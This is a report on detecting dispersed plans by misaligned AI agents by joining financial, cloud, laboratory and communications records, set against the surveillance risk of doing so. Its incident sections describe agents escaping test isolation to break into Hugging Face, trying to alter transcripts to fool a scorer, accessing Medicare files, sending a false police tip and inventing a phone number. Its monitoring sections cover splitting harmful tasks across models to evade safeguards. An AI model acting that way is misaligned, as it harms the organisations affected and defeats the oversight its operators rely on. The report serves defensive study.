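# Joining data across domains to detect dispersed AI plans, and the political cost of doing so

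## What is a dispersed plan, and what would it mean to join the data?

A dispersed plan is a harmful plan whose steps look ordinary individually and are seen by different observers. For example, a bank might handle a payment, a cloud company might rent out computing, and a laboratory might fill an order, and none of them would have any reason to ask about the others. Intelligence services have long worried about terrorists using such plans. AI safety researchers now have the same worry about AI systems, because a capable system might carry one out without human direction, buying what it needs as any customer would.

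One proposed defence is data fusion, which means linking records from separate sources so that an analyst or a program can search them as one. Proponents argue that a government could join financial, commercial, communications and laboratory records, then use an AI to look for a pattern that no bank or laboratory could see alone. The joined records would also describe the lives of everyone in them, and critics fear what a government could do with that information.

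### The basic terms

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who define misalignment by goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and Joe Carlsmith, who defines it by unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Carlsmith's definition suits this subject better, because a bank can record what a customer does but has no access to an AI's objectives.

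*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders might notice an AI that has escaped human control. It excludes the separate problem of a person directing an AI to commit a crime, although a supplier might be unable to tell the two cases apart. It also cautions that describing an AI as "pursuing goals" or "evading detection" is a convenience and implies nothing about whether a machine has intentions as people do.

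An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent adapts as it goes, can delegate work to other agents, and works with little or no human oversight. Agents can already handle some of the bureaucracy that ordinary customers face. In a test that Bollinger and colleagues describe, researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions told an agent to build an iOS app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent finished the job for about $1,000 with one human intervention, which proved unnecessary. In a separate instance, it made up a telephone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until they went through the logs.

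Observers are often separated by boundaries between agencies, sectors or countries that information does not routinely cross. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001 on the United States, described several ways information failed to pass between American agencies. An agency might hold information that others could have had, but nobody asked for it. It might send the information out, but only through a closed channel. Or somebody might ask for it, but the agency could not share it. Companies face similar boundaries. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, observe that the organizations through which defenders exchange warnings often operate within a single industry or country.

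All-source analysis is intelligence work that starts with a question about some group or event and draws on every available kind of source to answer it. With data fusion, by contrast, a search through the combined records can start without a suspect.

A chokepoint is a supply or service that a plan needs and that few providers control. Chokepoints matter because those providers can check their customers without knowing anything about the rest of the plan.

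### Four ordinary customers

In a hypothetical case, a small company uses an AI agent for its office work, and the agent has begun pursuing an aim nobody at the company gave it. Over two weeks, the agent opens a business account, rents computing power, hires a contractor for some errands and paperwork, and orders routine services from a commercial laboratory. Each supplier runs its usual checks and finds a small customer who pays on time.

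| Observer | What the observer holds | What the observer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The account holder's identity papers; the date, amount and payee of each payment | What the payments bought |
| Cloud company | Billing details; the machines and hours rented | The purpose of the work; the customer's other purchases |
| Contractor | The job description, the messages and the fee | Whether a person wrote the messages; what the errands are for |
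| Laboratory | The order, the delivery address and the purpose that the customer stated | The computing that came before the order; the contractor's instructions |

An analyst who joined the four sets of records would see that one customer was behind all the transactions. The analyst would also see the sequence: a new account, a burst of computing, a laboratory order soon after, and a contractor waiting at the delivery address. The analyst might also notice that the company had never bought laboratory work before.

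The joined records would still not show the purpose. A two-person biotechnology start-up would leave much the same trail in its first fortnight, and so would a university group trying out a new supplier. The join gives the analyst a reason to ask the company a question. It also depends on some common element, such as a payer or an address, that shows that the four customers are one.

Some observers also see more than others. Because the payments go through the bank, it already has a list of the other observers, though not of what they sold. Detecting some dispersed plans may therefore require much less joining than the word "dispersed" suggests.

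An experiment cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues gives some support to the idea that splitting a task can hide it from a single observer. Jones and colleagues divided the writing of malicious code between two language models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus, and succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. But those models are now old, people rather than an AI divided the task, and the division got around the models' safeguards, which have little in common with a bank's or a laboratory's checks on its customers. The evidence for a complete dispersed plan by an AI is even thinner. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, that they knew of no confirmed case of the loss of control they set out to detect.

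### How AI agents differ from human conspirators

Human conspirators have to find one another, agree on something and stay in touch. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on the law and economics of price-fixing, which distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. Explicit collusion involves secret meetings, written agreements or other communication, while tacit collusion only requires firms to watch and match one another's moves. Investigators do best against explicit collusion because meetings and messages leave evidence. An AI agent doesn't need to meet anyone or travel, and Bollinger and colleagues say it has no ideology, associates or communications network for an investigator to trace. Early on, an investigator could trace its lineage, meaning the company that built it and the setting in which somebody deployed it, but that link weakens as the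 agent acquires its own resources.

An AI agent that needs help with a plan can run more copies of itself, while a human group has to recruit people, any of whom may lose heart or talk to the police. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that human price-fixing is fragile because people have limited memory and are tempted to cheat, and asserts that AI agents have neither weakness. That claim concerns idealised agents setting prices, and it leaves open whether copies of a real system would stick to a long and varied plan. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), AI systems may also learn to collude simply because colluding benefits them, even where their developers never intended it.

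But copies also resemble one another. Bollinger and colleagues say that shared habits, such as a preference for certain cloud providers or quirks of language, could identify an agent, and they rate the value of these traces as medium. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are more pessimistic because agents that adapt at every step would give defenders fewer repeated patterns to learn, and those patterns would go out of date sooner. Older automated attacks ran the same routine everywhere, so defenders who recognised one could block them all.

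Speed also favours the agent. Bollinger and colleagues contrast human campaigns, which unfold over weeks or months, with an agent that could acquire resources in hours, so a detector that relied on monthly reports would be too late. Agents can also work without sleep, but in the same study they rate round-the-clock activity as a poor clue because it is so easy to mimic.

An AI agent is most exposed through its dependence on computing. Unlike a human conspirator, it needs a computer running a large model for every step of its reasoning, and the most capable models run on the machines of a few cloud providers. Bollinger and colleagues call this the inference chokepoint ("inference" means running a trained model) and judge it the most reliable place to look for an escaped agent. But experts they interviewed said that an escaped agent's computing is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated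 traffic. The bill would hardly attract attention either, since the study estimates that a very active agent's output would cost around $75 a day. An agent might also break into somebody else's machines instead of paying. And if it ran on an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on private hardware, no model provider would see its requests.

An agent also has no body, so for physical steps it has to rely on equipment that somebody else controls, or on people it hires or deceives. Each of those people is a possible witness who may find the request odd and refuse it. This dependence probably helps detection more than anything else on the list, at least for plans that end in the physical world. An attack entirely over computer networks would involve no such witnesses.

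These differences remove many of the clues police use to find people, such as associates, journeys and careless talk. Investigators are left with commercial records, which is why there is interest in joining them.

### Three arrangements that go by the name of fusion

In public debate about data fusion, people often conflate three arrangements that differ a good deal in what they can find and what they put at risk.

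In a pooled database, the bank, the cloud company, the contractor's hiring platform and the laboratory all send copies of their records to one place. An analyst there can search every customer's records for a pattern without starting from a name. The operator has access to all the records, and so does anyone who steals them or gains authority over the operator.

Separate databases can be searched together without moving their records into one place. The 9/11 Commission recommended this arrangement for American security agencies. Each agency would keep its own database and let other agencies search it, with rules governing access to particular data and an audit trail recording who made each query. The Commission criticized the older system because officials had to demonstrate a "need to know" before they could see anything, a requirement that assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need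 what.

How much a cross-database search protects people depends on which questions its operators allow. If an analyst may ask only about a named company already under suspicion, the four suppliers in the example reveal very little. If the analyst may search for a pattern across all four suppliers' customers, the search does nearly everything a pooled database would, and leaving the records in place does little to protect those customers.

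A tip is the most modest of these arrangements, in which one holder notices something and tells another. For example, the laboratory might find an order strange and alert the bank or the police, without anyone sharing other customers' records. But by definition, every step of a dispersed plan looks ordinary to the company that handles it, so nobody has anything to report. Tips work against plans that are slightly less well hidden, which may be most of them.

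Real proposals mix these forms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend a common format for security alerts, which would make tips quicker and easier to act on. They also recommend an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, an international body that would gather signals about hostile agents from AI companies and cloud platforms and analyse them together. The exchange would pool warning signs, which are much narrower than full records of everybody's purchases.

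### The two claims in dispute

The case for joining records on a large scale depends on the claim that a dispersed plan can't be detected any other way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues supply the best argument for this claim. They report that attackers have begun to spread the steps of an operation over several AI models and vendors, and they conclude that if this continues, no single point of observation will be enough. They also describe, however, a campaign against about thirty organisations that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could see the wider campaign because the attackers had run it through its own product. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that advantage to fade, but they still recommend only partial measures, including identifiers for agents and decoy systems to attract them. They do not propose a general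 joining of bank and laboratory records.

Bollinger and colleagues also do not say "only". They think that monitors could begin now with public and semi-public sources, but concede that many of the most telling traces are in private company systems and that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time. They propose structured data-sharing with the companies that run the infrastructure. Both studies support the view that somebody must combine signals from several holders, but neither shows that the combined data must cover the whole population.

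The claim is urgent because discovering a plan late could be disastrous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI secretly prepares a biological attack and then releases a contagious, lethal virus. A vaccine would take months or years, and many people could die in the meantime. Records that only explain such an attack afterwards would be of little use.

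The opposing claim is that building such a system creates a danger comparable to the one it guards against. During a dispute with the US Department of War over how the department could use Anthropic's models, the company's head, Dario Amodei, described how this could happen. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he wrote, could combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full portrait of anyone, and could do so for huge numbers of people without an analyst's labour. The same method that reveals a plan in an AI's purchases could therefore expose the life of a political opponent. Two American civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), made a similar case to a federal appeals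 court, warning that AI tools applied to the government's immense datasets can invade privacy, chill speech and aid discriminatory profiling.

Amodei and the civil-liberties groups were writing about surveillance in general, not about a system for catching misaligned AI. Their evidence shows that the danger is serious. Showing that it is comparable to a catastrophe also requires an argument that the loss of privacy can lead to power concentration, in which a person or small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse.

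If both claims hold, a society has to choose between two grave risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the threat of catastrophe could justify very extensive surveillance. But if a laboratory's check on its own customers, or a narrow comparison of two lists, would stop the plan, the main argument for joining everybody's records fails, however dangerous the AI is.

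## In real cases, was the warning missed because data were not joined?

Past cases partly test the claim that only joining data can reveal a dispersed plan. In each case below, someone had a record of the danger, but it reached the people who could act on it late or not at all. The useful details are who held which piece and when, what would have brought the pieces together, and whether doing so would have required records about the general population.

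### The September 11 attacks

In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect it was tracking to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, had a valid US visa. In March it learned that another man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA neither put the men on a watchlist nor told the FBI. Both men settled in San Diego under their own names and later took part in the hijackings.

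The FBI also had relevant information in separate offices. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui after staff at his flight school reported him. The agents had not seen the Phoenix memo. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

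Joining these pieces would have taken very little data. The CIA needed to add two names to an existing watchlist, which border officials could have checked when Mihdhar re-entered the country in July 2001. The Phoenix agent's proposal to gather visa details on people applying to flight schools was broader, but it would have covered only one small group in one industry.

Joining the pieces also did not guarantee success. In late August 2001 an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA finally noticed the two men's travel, and they went onto the watchlist. The FBI then treated the search for them as routine and gave it to one agent. The Commission thought that with more resources and a different approach, investigators might have found the men, but would also have needed luck. The US Defense Department drew a much broader lesson from the attacks and started Total Information Awareness, a research programme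 for searching many kinds of records at once.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members for their study *Aum Shinrikyo*. They describe how the group bought chemicals and equipment through front companies and made sarin on its own land near Mount Fuji. The group also bought a sheep station in Western Australia.

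This is the human case that most resembles a dispersed plan. Chemical suppliers saw orders from firms that appeared ordinary, neighbours of the plant complained of fumes, and police forces in different prefectures had separate files on violence connected with the group. Comparing sales of sarin's ingredients with the ownership of the buyers might have brought the group under suspicion before the Matsumoto attack. The comparison would have involved a short list of chemicals and the companies that bought them.

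By the end of 1994, however, the police no longer needed it, and their slowness to act was a bigger problem than a lack of information. They had found residue of sarin production in soil near the group's plant, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The group destroyed most of its sarin and disguised the plant, but kept enough of an ingredient to make more. Police were cautious about confronting a religious organisation, and they scheduled the raid on its premises for 22 March. The group heard about the raid and attacked the subway on 20 March.

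The investigation at Matsumoto also showed how chemical records can mislead. Police searched the home of Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident whose wife was gravely injured in the gas attack, and found chemicals there. They treated him as a suspect for months, although he was innocent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and looked for help with the test.

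Most of what is known about the scale comes from three researchers at the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that some agents' records of their own actions were unreliable.

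OpenAI had the early evidence for weeks. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the first message on the agents' message board to 12 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and noticed that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic took Artifactory down, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

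Part of the problem was a gap in knowledge between teams at the same company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the board was.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company caught the intrusion by using a language model to sort and correlate signals from its own security data. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but it did not know which model was behind it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

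According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Whichever date is right, neither company knew at the time that the attack came from OpenAI's own test.

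On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same incident. An alert the previous day had led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files they had left on an outside storage account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them, and that its own investigation had also turned up the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. A few credentials, an account and a server name were enough to connect the two investigations.

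Other companies also held traces of the agents' activity. The agents relayed traffic through a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and used public screenshot and paste sites. A detector that covered all these services might have noticed preparations from 9 July. But OpenAI had better evidence, earlier and in one place, and its responders had already linked the strange activity to the right test. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, in which software examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate with hindsight, and checking it was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

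The break-in was over by the time Hugging Face disclosed it, so a quicker comparison between the companies could not have prevented it. But the agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when they read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials. If OpenAI had compared technical details with Hugging Face at their first contact, it might have stopped the tests before then.

### Incidents that the affected bodies did not report

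Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had attacked it. In several other cases, the affected organisation learned what had happened from the AI company.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the episode in a review of its models' past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

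The warning then moved slowly at both OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces its path through documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

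Anthropic's agents caused smaller incidents during tests on real websites. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that they submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications through a public form, and the State Department processed none of them. Another agent sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder, but the website's spam filter caught it before homicide investigators saw it.

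| Incident | When the agent acted | When the AI company found out | When the affected body heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
| 20 US visa applications | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 (disputed) | Late September 2026 | 8 October |

The dates of the visa applications are uncertain. Those in the table come from a State Department official cited in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), published by the conservative American outlet PJ Media. *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, published by HuffPost's Greek edition, puts all 20 applications in 2026. If the official is right, Anthropic had records of most of them for over a year before anybody there recognised them.

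In all three incidents, the AI company already had the transcript of what its agent did. The affected body had a form or some server activity, with little to show that an AI had produced it. One message from the company was enough to join the two records. Asked about Medicare at a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he conceded that it is better to warn people with partial information. The Australian government is considering making such reports compulsory.

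However, somebody had to find these incidents before anyone could report them by email, and that took an enormous search. OpenAI told the inquiry's members that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day for AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data. Of these cases, this one best supports the idea that AI can find rare events in masses of records. But OpenAI was searching its own records of what its agents had done, which is very different from searching a population's bank payments and messages.

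The Australian government might also have caught the breach itself by monitoring one old website better, which would not have required anybody else's data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

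In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 ran a campaign through Anthropic's product. Anthropic reported that November that the attackers had posed as a security firm and split their operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless out of context. This method was close to that of a dispersed AI plan, although people chose the targets, so it was not a case of misaligned AI.

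Each target could see only the activity on its own network, and Anthropic's Claude model received one task at a time. Anthropic's investigators could link the tasks without getting records from anyone else. They closed the group's accounts and notified the affected organisations.

Attackers can remove that advantage by using more than one provider. An unsigned wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, describes a single operator who used two AI platforms together against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering the attacker's materials. The entry is weak evidence, and it does not establish whether either provider had noticed anything. If the work was split between them, neither provider could have seen all of it without information from the other. They could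 have exchanged details of suspicious accounts without pooling all their customers' records.

### Did the pieces need fusion, or a prompt report?

Advocates of fusion can fairly point out that the relevant information was held in separate places in almost every case, and that people report a warning sign only if they recognise it. CIA officers did not see why Mihdhar's visa mattered to the FBI, and OpenAI's on-call staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue. An analyst or an AI with a wider view might have understood what these signs meant. Hugging Face did detect its intruder this way, by correlating several signals.

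But the joins that would have helped were small, involving two names on a watchlist, the buyers of a few chemicals, a handful of technical details, or an email. None of these cases required the bank, communications and purchase records of a whole population. Aum Shinrikyo comes closest, because its purchases might have exposed the group before anyone had cause to suspect it, but the relevant records were only sales of a few dangerous ingredients.

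People were also slow to act after the information had been joined. The FBI assigned its search to one agent, the Japanese police took months to prepare a raid, and Services Australia initially rated the Medicare breach as low impact. With a larger database, the same people would have had more alerts to assess. For these cases, the evidence favours prompt reports and shared indicators, and staff with the authority to act on them.

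It is harder to say whether the same would hold for a misaligned AI with a serious plan, because none of the AI incidents was an attempt to take over anything. OpenAI (2026) first described the Hugging Face attack as an effort to obtain test solutions, and Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The Medicare agent was looking up statistics, and the agents that filled in visa forms were doing test exercises. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did look for ways to alter their transcripts, but where they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, and they did not mention deceiving people.

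Many of the steps were also conspicuous. Breaking into a server or taking over an administrator's account leaves signs that a security team knows how to look for. A true dispersed plan would leave no such signs, so prompt reporting might do little against it.

The sample is also skewed. The September 11 and Aum Shinrikyo plots are famous because they ended in attacks, so they reveal little about plots that ordinary policing stopped. The AI incidents became known mostly because a company searched its own logs and disclosed what it found, which may make company logs look like a better safeguard than they are. An agent running on private hardware would leave no such logs with an AI company, so if one has already carried out a plan unnoticed, that case is missing from this list.

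## What traces would an AI's plan leave, and who holds them?

A dispersed plan would leave records even if it involved no break-in. An AI agent has to run on somebody's computers, and to act in the physical world it has to make payments, place orders or ask people to do things. Whether joining those records would help depends on who holds them and how much each holder could work out from its own records.

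Bollinger and colleagues describe these traces in the most detail, in a June 2026 study for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce.

### The Arcadia Impact study

Over twelve weeks, the five authors reviewed research on open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public information), cybersecurity, AI safety and technology governance. They also interviewed 14 experts under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. The interviews provide less evidence for any single trace than the total suggests, because the chapter on computing infrastructure draws on four of them and the chapter on behaviour on three.

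The study describes two kinds of AI that monitors might look for. A "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. In one hypothetical case, an agent inside an AI company gets extra computing power through plausible requests, then copies itself to outside machines before anyone tries to isolate it. In "institutional compromise", an organisation deliberately lets an agent into its systems, and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended. In the example, a defence ministry's logistics system reroutes supplies on its own judgement for six months, giving explanations that satisfy its supervisors.

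The paper argues that institutional compromise requires no capability that AI systems lack today. It cites a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, which began when a coding agent with a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt a live system. But a dispersed plan looks more like power-seeking by an agent, because it involves outsiders. An agent that stays within its authorised access leaves little for outsiders to notice until it starts acquiring resources elsewhere.

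The study lists twelve traces, sorted by type. "Feasibility" is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace with current open-source methods, and "value" is how much it would reveal. The last column adds who holds each trace, inferred from the study's descriptions.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High | Users; public websites |
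| Work far more thorough or skilled than the task called for | High | High | Whoever receives or suffers the work |
| Traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Telecommunications companies; model providers |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an agent is doing | Medium | High | The organisation using the agent |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Cloud and hosting companies |
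| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Public record |
| Activity and leaked keys in public code repositories | High | Medium | Public record |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Public record |
| Weak security at suppliers of AI products | Medium | Medium | Suppliers; security-rating firms |
| Habits such as favoured domain names or cloud providers | Medium | Medium | Hosting companies; public record |
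| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | The organisation using the agent, or its target |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Online platforms |

The ratings are the study's own working assessments, and nobody has validated them against real incidents. They are also rough, because activity at an inhuman pace has medium feasibility here but low feasibility in a separate table in the study.

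Some of the highest ratings went to clues that a clumsy agent would leave. The behaviour experts favoured excessive thoroughness because human attackers tend to do the minimum, whereas an AI might disguise a whole codebase when disguising one function would be enough. They also suggested looking for great skill applied to a trivial target. Neither clue would help much in detecting an agent that placed a few ordinary orders.

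The interviewees also disagreed about how to search. One expert on behaviour thought anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal activity, was the best way to find a threat nobody had seen before. But a security engineer who had spent years trying to flag odd server activity automatically said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. This is discouraging for catching the first plan of its kind, because there would be no earlier attack to describe.

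### What each holder can see

The company that runs the model could be the best-informed observer. Its logs can include the agent's instructions, its answers and its calls to outside tools, tied to an account. But those logs may be incomplete. Bollinger and colleagues report that some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. If the agent works on a customer's own computer, the customer holds much of the record of what it did there. If a software company has built the agent into a product, that company can compare the agent's behaviour across hundreds of clients, while each client sees only its own activity.

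Besides keeping rental records, cloud companies can learn something about a customer's work without reading it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests classifying what chips are doing from signs such as their power draw and memory use, and compares this to the tools that cloud companies already offer for spotting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Such a classifier might distinguish training a model from running one, but it would not reveal whether the model was planning an attack or answering customer complaints.

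Banks and payment firms can see purchases from several suppliers at once, but little is known about what an AI agent's finances would look like. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for unusual bills, purchases of computing and cryptocurrency flows. They concede that an agent's payments are hard to tell from other automated payments and call for dedicated research. One of their interviewees warned that analysts could read too much into cryptocurrency records when trying to identify a particular agent.

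For this report, the study's biggest omission is the records of suppliers and laboratories. None of its twelve traces is a laboratory order or a delivery of goods. The study looked for an AI that had escaped control, wherever it might be heading, and not for the steps of a physical plan. Yet a supplier may be able to recognise a dangerous order without outside help. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can do this by screening what customers request.

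A telecommunications company can see when a machine contacted a model provider and how much data it sent, but encryption normally hides the content. Bollinger and colleagues say that UK law already requires internet providers to keep a year of records. They propose finding out, before anyone writes new legislation, whether anonymised totals from those records would be useful.

The public record is the easiest source to search. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared online and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. These transcripts show that deployed systems sometimes deceive people or ignore instructions, but they are not evidence of an AI operating independently. An escaped agent would have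 no user to post its transcripts. Incident databases similarly depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong and recognising that an AI might be responsible.

### The case for watching a few model providers

Bollinger and colleagues' case for watching the inference chokepoint rests on hardware. A cybersecurity director told them that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. An agent without such hardware has to send its requests to one of a few providers, at known internet addresses. Disguising its purchases or writing style better would not remove that dependence.

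The director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", and the study relies on that judgement without testing it. Ordinary software developers send requests to the same addresses all day, so only unusual volumes or timing would probably stand out, according to the study. The study is also inconsistent about access. According to its summary, monitors could watch this traffic without special privileges, but according to its more detailed assessment, most of the relevant network data is not public. A telecommunications company or a model provider could do the monitoring far more easily than a charity.

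The approach fails if a capable agent runs on private hardware, because the study estimates that a fully local agent leaves close to zero outside traces. One of its interviewees played down this threat, saying that models on computers costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart" and that rising hardware prices would push more AI work towards large providers. But an agent could run on a more expensive computer, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that open models are catching up quickly. In April 2026 the developer of GLM-5.1, an open model, reported that it had beaten Claude 4.6 on a test of analysing software vulnerabilities. As such models improve, the chokepoint will depend less on who has the best model and more on who can get a dozen or so chips.

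### What intelligence services could add

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a dozen chips are hard to find. He was studying a different problem, how governments could enforce an international ban on certain AI research, and he catalogues 28 possible mechanisms. Financial intelligence might reveal chip rentals or hiring, and intercepted communications might show that a banned project was under way. Human intelligence would include interviews with researchers and people close to them. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects.

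Even so, Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes on which intelligence services learned these methods. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, though he did not try to analyse the question fully. Research becomes easier to detect when it moves to larger experiments.

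Scher writes mostly about research done by people. A secret project would be even harder to find if it had no staff who might reveal it. He expects AI systems to take over much of the research, after which a project might need only computing power.

Scher identifies one advantage, which is that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. That is a reason to search AI companies' logs before searching the population's bank records, as long as the logs contain the agent's activity and not just human customers' private conversations.

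### Work divided among AI companies

An agent that used several model providers would still send its requests through the chokepoint, but each provider might receive only a harmless-looking part of them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that human attackers already direct AI models this way. The campaign against Mexican government bodies combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and another used an open DeepSeek model for simple reconnaissance and Claude for harder tasks.

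The same difficulty can arise inside one company. *Magnet* (2026) notes that many misuse detection systems assume a harmful request will be visible within a single conversation. Its experiments with nine models split harmful tasks into innocuous parts, each handled in a separate session. The paper proposes keeping a running total of the capabilities that the sessions have provided. Repeated or harmless requests add nothing to the total, and each new component stays in it permanently.

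A running total works only if the company knows which sessions belong together. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a monitor that groups requests correctly can stop the task, but if it cannot tell an attacker's new identities from innocent users, stronger protection necessarily blocks more innocent requests. Outside information could help with the grouping. A payment firm, for example, might know that one customer was paying for several accounts. Bollinger and colleagues propose that providers share warning signs voluntarily, as banks do in fraud-prevention consortia. This would not require providers to hand over every customer's conversations.

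These findings mostly concern people trying to get harmful help from AI models. An AI that already had the necessary knowledge would have no reason to request it in pieces, but it would have to keep track of its own plan, and doing so could expose it.

### Which traces need joining?

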